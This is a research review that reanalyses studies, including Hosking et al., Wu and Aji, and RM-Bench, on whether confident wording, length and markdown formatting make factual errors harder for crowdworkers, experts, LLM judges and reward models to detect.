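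The map was also interactive and the markdown was not, so the links may not account for the whole difference. Wang and colleagues' experiment shows that markdown can be worse than a map for catching errors in verbal reasoning. It did not include a version in plain paragraphs, so it doesn't show whether markdown is better or worse than prose.

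## Confident wording: annotators reported fewer factual errors than experts found

An answer's wording, like its layout, can affect how many errors people report. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had language models answer in different tones and asked crowdworkers, people recruited online for short paid tasks, to mark the errors. Crowdworkers reported factual errors in 2.2% of the assertive answers, while experts found them in 24.6%. For cautious answers, the figures were closer, at 7.1% and 12.5%. The experiment measured error reports directly, as the full test requires, but it varied wording instead of formatting. The models also wrote new answers for each tone, so the errors themselves differed between tones.

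### How the experiment worked

The prompts asked for summaries of news articles, product descriptions and answers to how-to questions. Five models from 2023 responded to them, once without extra instructions (the baseline) and once with each of four instructions that the crowdworkers could not see. One was to answer "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", and another was to answer "in a cautious, defensive and uncertain way". The other two asked for simple language, as if for a child, or complex language with long words and technical terms. This produced 1,500 answers, about 300 per condition, and crowdworkers made 7,200 annotations, including quality checks. Judging by their ratings, the instructions did change the tone, although simple answers also seemed less assertive.

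One group of crowdworkers rated each answer's overall quality from 1 to 5. A second group marked whether it contained each of seven types of error, with instructions to judge each type separately and to look up facts on Wikipedia or Google. They earned £0.60 for each pair of answers, and median pay was over £13 an hour, so a typical pair took less than three minutes. In that time an annotator had to read the prompt, sometimes a whole news article, and check two answers for all seven types of error, so many annotators probably looked up very little.

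An instruction about tone might change how many errors a model makes, so the three authors, the "experts" in this comparison, marked the errors in 300 of the answers themselves. They excluded refusals; the cautious instruction had raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%. Their reported percentages are consistent with expert samples of 48 to 60 answers per condition.

Each cell below gives the percentage of answers in which crowdworkers reported an error, followed by the percentage in which experts found one.

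| Type of error | Baseline | Cautious | Assertive | Simple | Complex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual error | 4.3 / 20.3 | 7.1 / 12.5 | 2.2 / 24.6 | 5.1 / 25.0 | 4.4 / 18.6 |
| Misstates the request | 5.0 / 15.2 | 8.5 / 14.6 | 2.6 / 19.3 | 4.1 / 16.7 | 2.4 / 10.2 |
| Contradicts itself | 0.2 / 1.7 | 2.7 / 2.1 | 0.3 / 1.8 | 0.5 / 0.0 | 0.8 / 0.0 |
| Irrelevant content | 6.3 / 10.2 | 14.6 / 14.6 | 3.9 / 5.3 | 4.1 / 0.0 | 5.0 / 3.4 |
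| Formatting error | 3.2 / 0.0 | 9.0 / 4.2 | 2.0 / 0.0 | 2.9 / 3.3 | 3.7 / 3.4 |
| Repetition | 3.2 / 5.1 | 2.3 / 4.2 | 1.2 / 10.5 | 0.3 / 1.7 | 3.2 / 15.2 |

In every condition, crowdworkers reported fewer factual errors, misstatements of the request and repetitions than experts did. For factual errors, the gap was 16.1 points in the baseline, 5.4 in cautious answers and 22.3 in assertive ones. Compared with the baseline, crowdworkers reported more factual errors in the cautious answers, while experts found fewer. Hosking and colleagues attribute the experts' lower figure to length, since the cautious answers tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong.

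### Missed errors or general suspicion

Comparing the errors annotators reported with those experts found comes closer to measuring masking (formatting or wording that makes errors harder to notice) than a preference score does. The experts' count estimates how many errors the answers contained, and a liking for confident answers is less likely to affect a report of factual errors than a quality score. In this study, overall quality scores rose with assertiveness (a correlation of 0.68), and factual errors lowered them much less than refusals did.

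The gap in percentage points can still be misleading, because it grows with the number of errors even if raters catch the same share of them. For repetition, the gap was 1.3 points in simple answers and 12.1 in complex ones, but the crowdworkers' rate was about a fifth of the experts' in both. For factual errors, that ratio did change with tone, from 57% for cautious answers to 21% for the baseline and 9% for assertive answers.

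Part of that change may come from how the researchers combined annotations. They describe collecting four per answer and taking the majority verdict, which exaggerates differences between conditions when most annotators miss an error. If the share of errors each annotator independently noticed fell from 30% to 18%, the share recorded by this method would fall from about 22% to about 9%.

Crowdworkers can also report errors that are not there. Let e be the share of answers with an error, d the share of those that crowdworkers catch, and f the share of sound answers that they wrongly mark. Then

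reported rate = e × d + (1 − e) × f

If there were no false alarms, crowdworkers caught 21% of the factual errors in the baseline and 57% in the cautious answers. But if the cautious tone led them to wrongly mark 5% of the error-free answers, they caught only about 22% of the errors in cautious answers, almost the same as in the baseline. General suspicion of cautious answers could therefore explain the whole difference.

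Comparing annotators' and experts' verdicts on each answer would show which reported errors were real, whereas overall rates can hide much disagreement. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), two people marked similar numbers of errors in the same set of texts, 176 and 154, but the overlap between the passages they marked scored only 0.34 out of 1.

An earlier experiment in Hosking and colleagues' paper, covering 900 answers, gives reason to suspect that annotators report some errors that aren't there. The researchers included some answers that a model had written for a different prompt, which made them irrelevant but no more likely to be false or to contradict themselves. Crowdworkers still marked them more often for both faults. The researchers suggest that annotators form an early impression of an answer and let it influence their verdict on each type of error.

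The results for tone fit this explanation. Compared with baseline answers, crowdworkers marked errors more often in cautious answers for five of the six error types in the table, and less often in assertive answers for five of the six. Some of the extra errors they marked in cautious answers were real, since experts also found more irrelevant content there. Still, a change across so many types looks more like a shift in criterion (how readily crowdworkers accept an answer) than a specific difficulty in noticing false facts.

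### How reliable the expert figures are

The expert percentages come from few errors. They fit 12 factual errors in 59 baseline answers, 6 in 48 cautious ones and 14 in 57 assertive ones. A rough calculation that treats all the answers as independent puts the gap between experts and annotators about 2.2 standard errors higher for assertive answers than for cautious ones, but only 0.8 standard errors higher than for baseline answers. The study therefore gives some evidence that assertive and cautious wording differ, but little evidence that assertive wording hides more errors than a model's ordinary style.

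The experts also knew the hypothesis and could see the tone of each answer. Even without that problem, domain experts often disagree about facts. In *NewsBench* (2026), those who checked claims in AI-written news reached an agreement of 0.39, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. *DeepFact* (2026) measured its experts' accuracy by hiding claims with known answers among those they had to check. Hosking and colleagues did not test their own marks this way.

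### New answers for every tone

The greater weakness is that each instruction produced a different answer. Hosking and colleagues print extracts from several answers to a question about how to make sloe gin, a liqueur flavoured with sloes, the fruit of the blackthorn. In the baseline, Cohere's Command 52B model gave a recipe for steeping sloes in gin with sugar and spices. Its assertive answer gave a recipe for boiling them with sugar and water. Its cautious answer said that it didn't know much about sloe gin and explained how to make regular gin instead.

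These answers make different claims, and some are easier to check than others. An annotator might miss more errors in the assertive recipes because they contain more quantities and steps, even if the confident wording has no effect. Comparing against the expert marks adjusts for how many answers contain an error, but not for how hard the errors are to spot.

In the printed example, the layout changed along with the tone: the cautious answers from Command 52B and Llama 2 13B were both plain paragraphs, while the assertive ones both contained lists. One question is too few to show a pattern, but lists may explain part of the effect that the researchers attribute to assertive wording. Counting the list markers in all 1,500 answers would show whether tone and layout varied together.

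### Complexity and the "formatting" category

Complex language did not have the same apparent effect on reports of factual errors. Crowdworkers reported them in 5.1% of simple answers and 4.4% of complex ones, a difference that was not significant. Experts found them in 25.0% of simple answers (15) and 18.6% of complex ones (11), a difference that could easily be chance. Crowdworkers reported about a fifth as many errors as experts for simple answers and about a quarter as many for complex ones, so the study provides no evidence that complex wording hid false facts.

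The study's "formatting" category covers answers that ignored a layout or length requirement in the prompt, for instance by giving a paragraph when the user wanted a list. It doesn't measure how much markdown an answer used, so a heavily formatted answer could pass. Hosking and colleagues found no significant effect of assertiveness or complexity on crowdworkers' estimates of these errors. Crowdworkers did mark more of them in cautious answers than in the baseline (9.0% against 3.2%), but experts also found more, and the gap between the two groups changed little.

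None of these figures measures how headings or bullets affect error detection, but the finding about error reports also applies to markdown. Even when researchers ask specifically about errors, annotators' reports can depend on their general impression of an answer, which good formatting might improve.

Confident wording also differs from markdown because it can indicate how likely an answer is to be correct. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) simulated a system whose wording was as certain as the model's internal confidence. People told correct answers from wrong ones better with this wording than with the model's usual explanations. Readers may therefore be right to treat "I am not sure" as a warning, but they can't infer that an answer is doubtful from a lack of bullet points. Markdown can still affect tone indirectly,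 for example when someone shortens "this was probably caused by the storm" to "**Cause:** storm" and loses the hedge.

### Later tests of wording

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, avoided the problem of new answers by planting errors in a model's reasoning and changing the tone only by swapping a few words. They used 400 moral scenarios, each with an image. Some of the reasoning was sound, and the rest had a missing step, a contradiction or an invented detail. Hedged versions used words such as "perhaps", and confident versions used words such as "definitely". The average difference in length was only 1.5 tokens (words or parts of words).

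Each of 800 participants read one piece of reasoning and said whether it contained an error. They reported an error 50.4% of the time when the wording was hedged, 47.0% when it was neutral and 40.5% when it was confident. Tone had no significant effect on how much they agreed with the model's verdict or trusted the model.

Park and colleagues conclude that confident wording makes people detect fewer errors. However, their percentages for each tone appear to include cases with sound reasoning, where any reported error is a false alarm. Participants reported errors in 15.5% of the sound cases, 39.4% of those with a missing step, 69.0% of those with a contradiction and 66.3% of those with an invented detail. These rates average 58% across the three flawed types and 48% across all four. The percentages for the three tones average 46%, which fits only if they include the sound cases. Confident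 wording may therefore have made people less willing to report errors in general, even where the reasoning was sound. Separate false-alarm rates for each tone would show whether it did.

Participants also seemed to report errors when they disliked the conclusion. When the reasoning was sound, 4% reported an error if the verdict matched the collection's label, compared with 27% if it contradicted the label. Similarly, Hosking and colleagues' annotators marked irrelevant answers as false.

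Steyvers and colleagues also measured how well people could tell right answers from wrong ones. They asked 179 people to estimate the chance that a model's answer was correct, and varied the certainty and length of the explanation without changing the answer. People gave higher estimates when the explanation began "I am sure" than when it began "I am not sure". Longer explanations also raised their estimates, but did not make them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A randomly chosen correct answer got a higher estimate than a wrong one 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with a single sentence about certainty, where 50% is chance. Most participants knew little about the subjects, so confident wording could not have made them much worse at spotting errors.

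LLM judges also seem to prefer certainty. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) reports that every judge it tested, including GPT-4o, tended to mark answers down for expressing uncertainty. Those judges are now old, and the study measured the grades they gave, not whether they could find the errors.

*But it sounded confident* (Denecke and Gabarron, 2026) found that a chatbot's tone had little effect on how people judged its medical advice. The study showed 115 people 15 chatbot exchanges about problems such as chest pain and rashes. Averaged over the exchanges, about 75% agreed that the accurate advice was accurate, and about 23% agreed that the inaccurate advice was accurate. However, the study did not vary tone independently of accuracy and disclaimers, and everyone saw the exchanges in the same order. Participants also tended to see the chatbot as confident even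 when its phrasing was tentative, so the difference in wording may have been too slight for them to notice.

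## Planted factual errors against short or ungrammatical answers

Hosking and colleagues could not control which errors their models made. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023, published 2025) planted factual errors in some answers and made others too short or badly written, then had crowdworkers, experts and two LLM judges choose between them. Every group of raters scored answers with one minor factual error above correct answers that were half as long or had grammatical mistakes, and crowdworkers hardly penalised even serious errors. The study varied length and language instead of markdown. Raters first chose the better answer, then judged accuracy separately in a second round, which comes closer to the full test.

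### Twelve versions of each answer

Wu and Aji chose 40 general questions that need no special expertise, such as how to deal with stress. For each question, GPT-4 wrote a correct answer, three answers with factual errors (one with a single minor error, one with about three minor errors and one with about three major errors), and two answers with correct facts but spelling or grammatical mistakes. It wrote each of these six answers in two lengths, about 100 words and about 50. Wu and Aji checked every answer by hand because GPT-4 sometimes left out the flaws.

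Minor errors were mostly invented names or wrong numbers. For example, one answer about stress recommended meditating with an invented professional called John Zen. The answer with major errors recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a mixture of flute-playing and yoga. A reader would have to look up John Zen to catch that error, but could tell that the coffee advice was wrong without checking.

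The 12 versions make 66 pairs, and showing each pair in both orders for 40 questions gives 5,280 comparisons. A pool of 377 crowdworkers in the United States judged all of them, as did GPT-4 and Claude-1, an early Anthropic model. Twenty experts in English, rather than in the subjects of the questions, judged a sample of 200. Each expert had at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country. Raters could pick either answer or call a tie.

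The researchers ranked the versions with Elo ratings, a system from chess, by treating each comparison as a game. Every version starts at 1000. When version A meets version B, the expected result for A is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where R_A and R_B are the current ratings. A's rating then changes by 32 times the difference between the actual result (1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie, 0 for a loss) and E, and B's changes by the same amount in the other direction. The order of the games affects the ratings, so the researchers repeated the calculation with 10,000 random orders. The formula is the Bradley–Terry rule on a different scale: a lead of 100 points means an expected result of 0.64, and a lead of 400 points means 0.91.

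Each cell below gives the rating of the 100-word version, followed by that of the 50-word version.

| Kind of answer | Crowdworkers | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1091 / 970 | 1162 / 1029 | 1482 / 1096 | 1320 / 1052 |
| One minor factual error | 1074 / 1002 | 1137 / 964 | 1415 / 988 | 1265 / 997 |
| Several minor errors | 1032 / 952 | 1024 / 873 | 1206 / 851 | 1182 / 891 |
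| Several major errors | 1025 / 937 | 892 / 832 | 861 / 710 | 979 / 782 |
| Spelling mistakes | 1041 / 941 | 1138 / 986 | 1213 / 824 | 1126 / 841 |
| Grammatical mistakes | 1015 / 921 | 1108 / 855 | 771 / 582 | 904 / 662 |

Halving the length of a correct answer lowered its score from crowdworkers by 121 points, while adding about three major errors lowered it by only 66. Both LLM judges rated long answers with major errors above correct answers with grammatical mistakes, but below short correct ones.

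Some of these choices are defensible. The LLM judges' instructions listed level of detail as a criterion, and a full answer with one wrong number may be more useful than a correct answer half as long. GPT-4 also preferred an answer that advised drinking ten cups of coffee to one that gave sound advice in poor English, which is harder to defend.

### How far the experts differed

The experts differed from the crowdworkers mainly in how they rated factual errors, and from the models mainly in how they rated grammatical mistakes. When a long correct answer is compared with a long answer containing major errors, the ratings imply an expected score for the correct answer of 0.83 with experts and 0.59 with crowdworkers. Grammatical mistakes lowered a correct answer's rating by 54 points with experts, 416 with Claude-1 and 711 with GPT-4. Only the experts rated answers with major errors well below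 both ungrammatical answers and short ones.

The expert ratings are less precise, because each version appeared in only about 33 expert comparisons, against 880 for crowdworkers. If all judgments are treated as independent, the standard error of a gap between two versions is roughly 65 points for experts and 17 for crowdworkers. The experts' 216-point preference for grammatical mistakes over major errors is fairly secure. The crowdworkers' 10-point preference the other way could easily be chance, but their 55-point preference for major errors over short correct answers probably is not. The experts' ratings also started at 1000 and had too few comparisons to settle fully, so their real preferences were probably somewhat stronger than the table suggests.

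On individual comparisons, experts agreed with the other raters only slightly more than chance would predict. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.08 with crowdworkers, 0.09 with GPT-4 and 0.14 with Claude-1, while the two models scored 0.51 with each other. Experts and crowdworkers still ranked the twelve versions in a similar order (a rank correlation of 0.83), because averaging cancels out much of the disagreement.

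The same thing happens with ordinary model answers. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, examined 2,885 comparisons in which the experts all agreed among themselves, as did the crowdworkers. The two groups picked opposite winners in 9.2% of these comparisons, yet ranked the six models identically. Preference training typically uses the individual verdicts, so the matching rankings do little to protect it from these disagreements.

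### Asking about accuracy separately

Wu and Aji argue that a single overall judgment mixes several qualities in unknown proportions. They therefore collected separate ratings for accuracy (correct facts and consistent logic), helpfulness (relevance and depth) and language, and calculated an Elo ranking for each. People gave all three ratings on one screen, while GPT-4 received a separate request for each.

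| Answer | Crowd: overall | Crowd: accuracy | GPT-4: overall | GPT-4: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1091 | 1056 | 1482 | 1200 |
| Correct but short | 970 | 963 | 1096 | 1158 |
| One minor error | 1074 | 1026 | 1415 | 1120 |
| Several minor errors | 1032 | 1036 | 1206 | 993 |
| Several major errors | 1025 | about 1030 | 861 | 794 |
| Grammatical mistakes | 1015 | 1015 | 771 | 1018 |

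GPT-4's ranking improved greatly. The short correct answer moved from 319 points behind the long answer with one minor error to 38 points ahead of it. Correct answers with grammatical mistakes moved from 90 points behind answers with major errors to 224 points ahead. Poor grammar still seems to have lowered the accuracy ratings, since the ungrammatical answers remained about 100 points behind answers with one minor error.

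The crowdworkers' ratings did not improve when they were asked specifically about accuracy. They rated correct answers only about 26 points above answers with major errors, and among short answers the gap was 8 points. The experts' accuracy ratings were close to their overall ratings, so they had apparently already been giving accuracy a lot of weight.

### Missed or outweighed?

Asking a rater to score accuracy separately can help show why the rater preferred a wrong answer. If the rater then scores accuracy correctly, the rater probably noticed the error the first time but gave other qualities more weight. If the accuracy score is no better, the rater probably missed the error.

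By this test, GPT-4 could detect most major errors but had given more weight to grammar. Some of its written explanations support this, since they identify the factual errors even though GPT-4 chose the answer with major errors over the short correct one.

GPT-4 did worse on minor errors. Even on accuracy, it put the correct answer only 80 points above the one with a single minor error, which gives an expected result of 0.61. If GPT-4 chose the correct answer whenever it caught the error and otherwise split its choices evenly, it caught the error in only about 22% of cases. Crowdworkers seem to have missed most of even the major errors, with an expected result of about 0.54. Since some of those errors were absurd, the crowdworkers probably missed them because they weren't reading closely rather than because they lacked knowledge.

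The test has two weaknesses. Asking raters about accuracy may make them check more carefully, so an error they report in the second round may be one they missed in the first. Raters might also have missed an error however the answer looked, so a missed error doesn't prove that the answer's appearance hid it.

Wu and Aji's data offer rough evidence that small errors may be easier to overlook in longer answers. One minor error lowered GPT-4's accuracy rating by 142 points in a short answer and 80 in a long one. Several minor errors lowered it by 301 and 207 points, while major errors lowered it by about the same amount at both lengths (412 and 406). However, GPT-4 wrote the long and short answers separately, so the errors were not identical, and one error is also a larger share of a 50-word answer. The data can't show whether grammatical mistakes make factual errors easier to miss, because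 no answer combined the two.

None of this estimates how markdown affects ratings. A grammatical mistake is a defect and may suggest careless work, but a lack of formatting is not a defect, so a rater who takes off hundreds of points for bad grammar won't necessarily add any for headings.

### Newer judges and newer accuracy ratings

GPT-4 and Claude-1 are obsolete, and later judges catch planted errors much more often. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave seven judges pairs of answers to 2,092 questions, with one planted error in each pair. Most judges scored above 90% on most measures, but length still misled some of them. On 245 harder items, Llama 3.3 70B picked the correct answer both before and after a formal rewrite 73.9% of the time. When the researchers instead padded the wrong answer to about twice its length, Llama was right both times on only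 32.2% of items. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 84.7% on both tests.

In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed models 500 pairs of solutions to school mathematics problems and asked only about correctness. They gave each wrong solution markdown headings, typeset formulas and a boxed final answer, and left the correct one as plain text. Claude Opus 4.6 picked the correct solution 97.6% of the time, gpt-oss-120b 95.2% and Gemma 4 26B 91.2%. So heavy formatting rarely leads a judge to pick the wrong answer when it is asked about correctness and can check the error.

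Warning the judges to ignore formatting slightly lowered all three scores. In a parallel test, a warning about fake citations raised Opus's score from 78.8% to 90.6%. If the judges had detected the errors but given formatting more weight, the formatting warning should have helped. Having each judge review its first verdict for bias did help, raising Gemma's score to 95.6%. The remaining failures therefore look more like missed errors. But Yin and colleagues report no results for pairs in which both solutions were plain, so the judges might have made the same mistakes without the formatting.

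Crowdworkers also had trouble rating accuracy in SummEval, a 2021 collection of 1,600 machine-written news summaries. Three experts and five crowdworkers gave each summary separate scores for coherence, fluency, relevance and consistency with the article's facts. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, found a correlation of 0.006 between the two groups' scores for factual consistency. An LLM judge's scores correlated with the experts' at 0.605. Each crowdworker's scores correlated with those of the other crowdworkers at about 0.63, so they were not answering at random.

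Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026) report in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* that the crowdworkers treated the four criteria as almost interchangeable. This looks like a halo effect, in which a general impression influences the ratings on each criterion. Hosking and colleagues suspected the same effect in their annotators. But Narayanan found that the crowdworkers' overall impressions were also nearly unrelated to the experts' (0.068), so a halo effect cannot be the whole explanation. The experts, unlike the crowdworkers, had also seen one another's scores before a second round of rating.

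Crowdworkers can do better when their main task is judging truth. In the fact-checking experiments of *In Crowd Veritas* (2025), they tended to give higher truthfulness ratings to statements that experts judged more truthful. Someone rating a single statement for truth has fewer distractions than someone comparing two whole answers on three qualities.

For LLM judges, naming accuracy as a criterion may matter more than asking about it in a separate request. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had recent models score criteria one at a time or all at once, and their main findings held either way. They did not ask for a single overall verdict, the task on which GPT-4 had gone wrong.

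Haldar and colleagues found signs that a judge model's score can leave out information present in its internal activity. They trained simple classifiers to predict experts' ratings from the internal activity of two judges. For factual consistency, agreement with experts rose from 0.53 for Qwen 3.5's own scores to 0.69 for the classifier, but for Gemma 3 it fell from 0.64 to 0.56. A judge's low accuracy therefore does not prove that its internal activity contained no sign of the error. The classifiers may have learned to recognise particular articles or summarising systems, since the same ones appeared in the training and test data.

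Even judges asked only about correctness tend to accept wrong answers more often than they reject correct ones. In *SLMJury* (2026), about 60–65% of the mistakes made by the three best small judges were false acceptances. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) identifies one cause, which is that a judge marks a wrong answer correct when it would have given the same answer itself. A separate accuracy rating or plainer formatting would not correct that.

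## Correct plain answers against wrong formatted ones: the RM-Bench test of reward models

Wu and Aji varied length and grammar but not markdown. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tested nearly 40 reward models on pairs of one correct and one wrong answer, varying the answers' length and markdown formatting. The model with the best average score picked the correct answer 74.7% of the time when both answers had the same style, but only 46.6% of the time when the wrong answer was longer or more heavily formatted. The best reward model now gets 93.5% of those harder pairs right.

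RM-Bench varied the formatting and kept the errors roughly the same, but it recorded which answer a reward model preferred instead of whether it rated each answer as correct. A wrong choice could therefore mean either that formatting hid the error or that it outweighed an error the model had detected. Some pairs contain two answers in the same format, and these can be used to test directly whether formatting hides errors.

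### How Liu and colleagues made the answers

RM-Bench covers four domains: chat, mathematics, code and safety. For chat, GPT-4o wrote answers to factual questions, then inserted errors into them, following a long prompt with 23 examples of how to do so. One example gives the human knee a third cruciate ligament, and another puts the Chinese city of Changchun in the wrong province. People then checked whether each original answer was correct and whether each altered one contained an error. Of 519 questions, 183 passed both checks.

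For mathematics and code, the researchers had GPT-4o answer each question several times and kept one correct and one incorrect solution, rather than planting errors. They checked the mathematics solutions against known answers and the code with automatic tests. One coding task is to write a function that rounds to the nearest whole number, with halves rounded away from zero, so that 14.5 becomes 15. The incorrect solution uses Python's built-in rounding, which rounds halves to the nearest even number and returns 14. Because the two solutions are separate attempts, they can differ in more than the error.

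The safety questions test whether a reward model can tell when to refuse. For 284 harmful requests, the correct answer is a refusal and the wrong answer gives dangerous help. For 157 harmless requests that sound alarming, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game, the correct answer helps and the wrong one refuses. A reward model can get these right without checking any facts, so they provide little evidence on whether formatting hides errors, but they make up a quarter of the overall scores.

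### Three versions of each answer

GPT-4o normally writes long answers in markdown, so its original answers became the *detailed markdown* versions. RM-Bench then asked GPT-4o to remove the formatting without altering the content, which gave the *detailed plain* versions. GPT-4o summarised those to produce the *concise* versions.

Each cell below gives the average number of tokens in the correct answers, followed by the number in the wrong ones.

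| Domain | Concise | Detailed plain | Detailed markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 40 / 40 | 351 / 406 | 423 / 489 |
| Mathematics | 319 / 321 | 500 / 504 | 720 / 720 |
| Code | 503 / 488 | 628 / 623 | 664 / 658 |
| Safety | 25 / 29 | 172 / 183 | 385 / 438 |

A detailed chat answer is about nine times as long as a concise one, even without markdown. Comparing a concise answer with a markdown one therefore mixes the effects of length, detail and formatting. Only comparing detailed answers with and without markdown comes close to isolating the effect of formatting.

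Even the detailed versions differ in more than formatting. The markdown versions of correct answers have 6% more tokens than the plain ones in code, 20% more in chat and 44% more in mathematics. Some of the extra tokens are formatting marks, but the content sometimes changed too. In a chat example about Schrödinger's cat, the markdown answer describes the sealed box, the radioactive atom and the poison, but the plain answer mentions none of them. In the rounding example, the wording is almost the same, except that the plain version introduces the steps with "First", "Second" and "Third" and the markdown version numbers them.

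The errors also vary with the length of the answer. In the concise wrong solution to the rounding task, the only mistake is in the code. Both detailed versions also falsely state that Python rounds halves away from zero. That statement could help a careful reader notice the problem, but it could also lead someone reading less carefully to dismiss it.

### Nine comparisons for each question

Liu and colleagues pair every version of the correct answer with every version of the wrong one, which gives nine comparisons. The reward model scores each answer separately, and a comparison counts as a success if the correct answer scores higher by any margin.

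RM-Bench includes the full grid for one 2024 reward model, FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1, on the chat questions. Each cell gives the share of pairs in which the model preferred the correct answer.

| | Wrong answer: concise | Wrong answer: detailed plain | Wrong answer: detailed markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct answer: concise** | 83.6% | 3.8% | 2.2% |
| **Correct answer: detailed plain** | 99.5% | 66.1% | 49.7% |
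| **Correct answer: detailed markdown** | 100.0% | 80.3% | 66.7% |

The *Normal* score averages the cells on the diagonal, where both answers have the same style. The *Easy* score averages the three cells below the diagonal, where the correct answer has the more elaborate style, and the *Hard* score averages the three above it, where the wrong answer does. FsfairX scored 93.3% on Easy, 72.1% on Normal and 18.6% on Hard.

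The paper gives two counts of chat questions, 183 in the text and 129 in a table of statistics. Every percentage in the grid corresponds to a whole number of successes out of 183 (83.61% is 153, for example), and most are impossible with 129, so the grid must come from the larger set.

FsfairX's Hard score of 18.6% makes the effect of markdown look much larger than it was. Two of the three Hard cells compare a concise correct answer with a wrong one about ten times as long, and FsfairX almost always chose the long answer. When markdown was the wrong answer's only stylistic advantage, FsfairX chose the correct answer about half the time.

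### Results in 2024

Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B had the highest average of the models tested in 2024, at 70.1%, but its scores differed greatly between domains. The safety row below is the plain average of its scores on the two kinds of safety question.

| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 94.7% | 80.0% | 33.9% |
| Mathematics | 87.6% | 65.9% | 28.4% |
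| Code | 75.9% | 56.9% | 30.7% |
| Safety | 97.7% | 96.1% | 93.4% |
| All four domains | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |

Liu and colleagues point out that the overall Hard score is below the 50% expected from guessing. The safety questions inflate even this score. Without them, Skywork's averages are 86.1% on Easy, 67.6% on Normal and 31.0% on Hard. The leading reward model of the time therefore preferred the wrong answer more than two times in three when style favored that answer.

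Style made little difference on the safety questions, probably because a refusal and a set of instructions for robbing a bank are so different that a bonus for headings rarely changes which one scores higher. Two solutions that differ in one line of algebra are much more alike, so the same bonus changes their ranking much more often.

A few models instead tended to favor the plainer answer. SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct scored 57.5% on Easy, 67.6% on Normal and 69.4% on Hard. SOLAR is a chat model trained directly on preferences, and Liu and colleagues scored each answer by how much more probable SOLAR made it than a reference model did. On harmful requests, it chose the refusal in 95.7% of pairs when the harmful answer had the more elaborate style, but in only 46.7% when the refusal did. In code, however, it did better on Easy (56.0%) than on Hard (42.5%).

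Four of the 36 models in the full results scored higher on Hard than on Easy. The labels "Easy" and "Hard" therefore fit raters that favor long, formatted answers. A model that favors short, plain answers can score high on Hard without being especially good at finding errors. SOLAR, for example, scored only 52.3% on Normal in mathematics.

### A constant bonus for style

Skywork's scores could mean that elaborate style made errors harder to detect, or that Skywork gave style extra points. A short calculation shows how well the second explanation accounts for the scores.

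Suppose that when both answers have the same style, the correct one leads by an average of *m*. The lead varies from question to question along a bell curve, and *m* is in units of that curve's spread. The reward model chooses correctly whenever the lead is above zero, so the z-score of its accuracy is *m*. Now suppose that the more elaborate style adds the same bonus, *b*, to any answer, whether correct or wrong. Then

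z(Easy) = m + b

z(Normal) = m

z(Hard) = m − b

Skywork's overall scores on Easy, Normal and Hard convert to z-scores of 1.23, 0.67 and −0.09, which fall in roughly even steps of 0.56 and 0.75. Setting the average penalty for being wrong (*m*) to 0.60 and the formatting bonus (*b*) to 0.66 predicts scores of 89.6%, 72.6% and 47.6%, all within about two points of the real ones. A bonus slightly larger than the average penalty can therefore push the Hard score below 50% with no loss of sensitivity.

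The calculation simplifies a good deal. Long answers get a much larger bonus over concise ones than markdown gets over plain text, and the overall scores mix domains where errors are easy to detect with domains where they are hard to detect. The pattern still appears within mathematics, where the steps are 0.74 and 0.98, and within code, where they are 0.53 and 0.68.

The same method can show how the bonus depends on the preferences used in training. Liu and colleagues tested reward models that started from the same 13-billion-parameter model and were each trained on 60,000 preferences from a different collection. The one trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare chatbots, scored 87.0% on Easy, 54.2% on Normal and 15.5% on Hard. The one trained on HH-RLHF, a collection of human preferences from Anthropic, scored 69.2%, 61.4% and 49.7%. Both were poor at detecting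 errors, but the fitted bonus for style was about four times as large for the Chatbot Arena model (about 1.07) as for the HH-RLHF model (0.25).

### Why the three averages cannot rule out masking

The roughly even steps look like evidence against masking, but masking could produce them too. Suppose that in plain text the correct answer leads by 1.0 on average. Formatting adds 0.5 to a correct answer but 1.0 to a wrong one, because it also hides half of the error's penalty. The average leads are then:

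| | Wrong answer: plain | Wrong answer: markdown |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct answer: plain** | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| **Correct answer: markdown** | 1.5 | 0.5 |

The correct answer's lead averages 0.75 across the two cells with matching formats. This is halfway between its lead when only the correct answer has markdown (1.5) and its lead when only the wrong one does (0.0), even though markdown has halved the reward model's sensitivity to correctness.

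This happens with any reward model that scores answers one at a time, as long as the leads vary by about the same amount in each cell. A wrong answer's extra gain from formatting lowers the lead by the same amount whether or not the correct answer is formatted, so it lowers the Normal average as well as the Hard one. To find masking, researchers have to compare the cells on the diagonal with each other.

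### The diagonal test

If markdown hid errors from a reward model, the model would be less accurate when both answers were in markdown than when both were in plain text. FsfairX showed no sign of this, choosing correctly in 122 of 183 markdown pairs and 121 of 183 plain ones. In a choice between two answers, d′ is √2 times the z-score of the accuracy, which gives 0.61 for markdown and 0.59 for plain text.

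The other two cells show how much markdown helped each kind of answer. Adding markdown only to the correct answer raised accuracy from 66.1% to 80.3%, or by 0.44 in z-scores. Adding it only to the wrong answer lowered accuracy from 66.1% to 49.7%, or by 0.42. These changes estimate the format gap that *SteerRM* defines, but on a different scale and separately for correct and wrong answers. Markdown helped both kinds of answer almost equally, whereas it would have helped wrong answers more if it had masked their errors.

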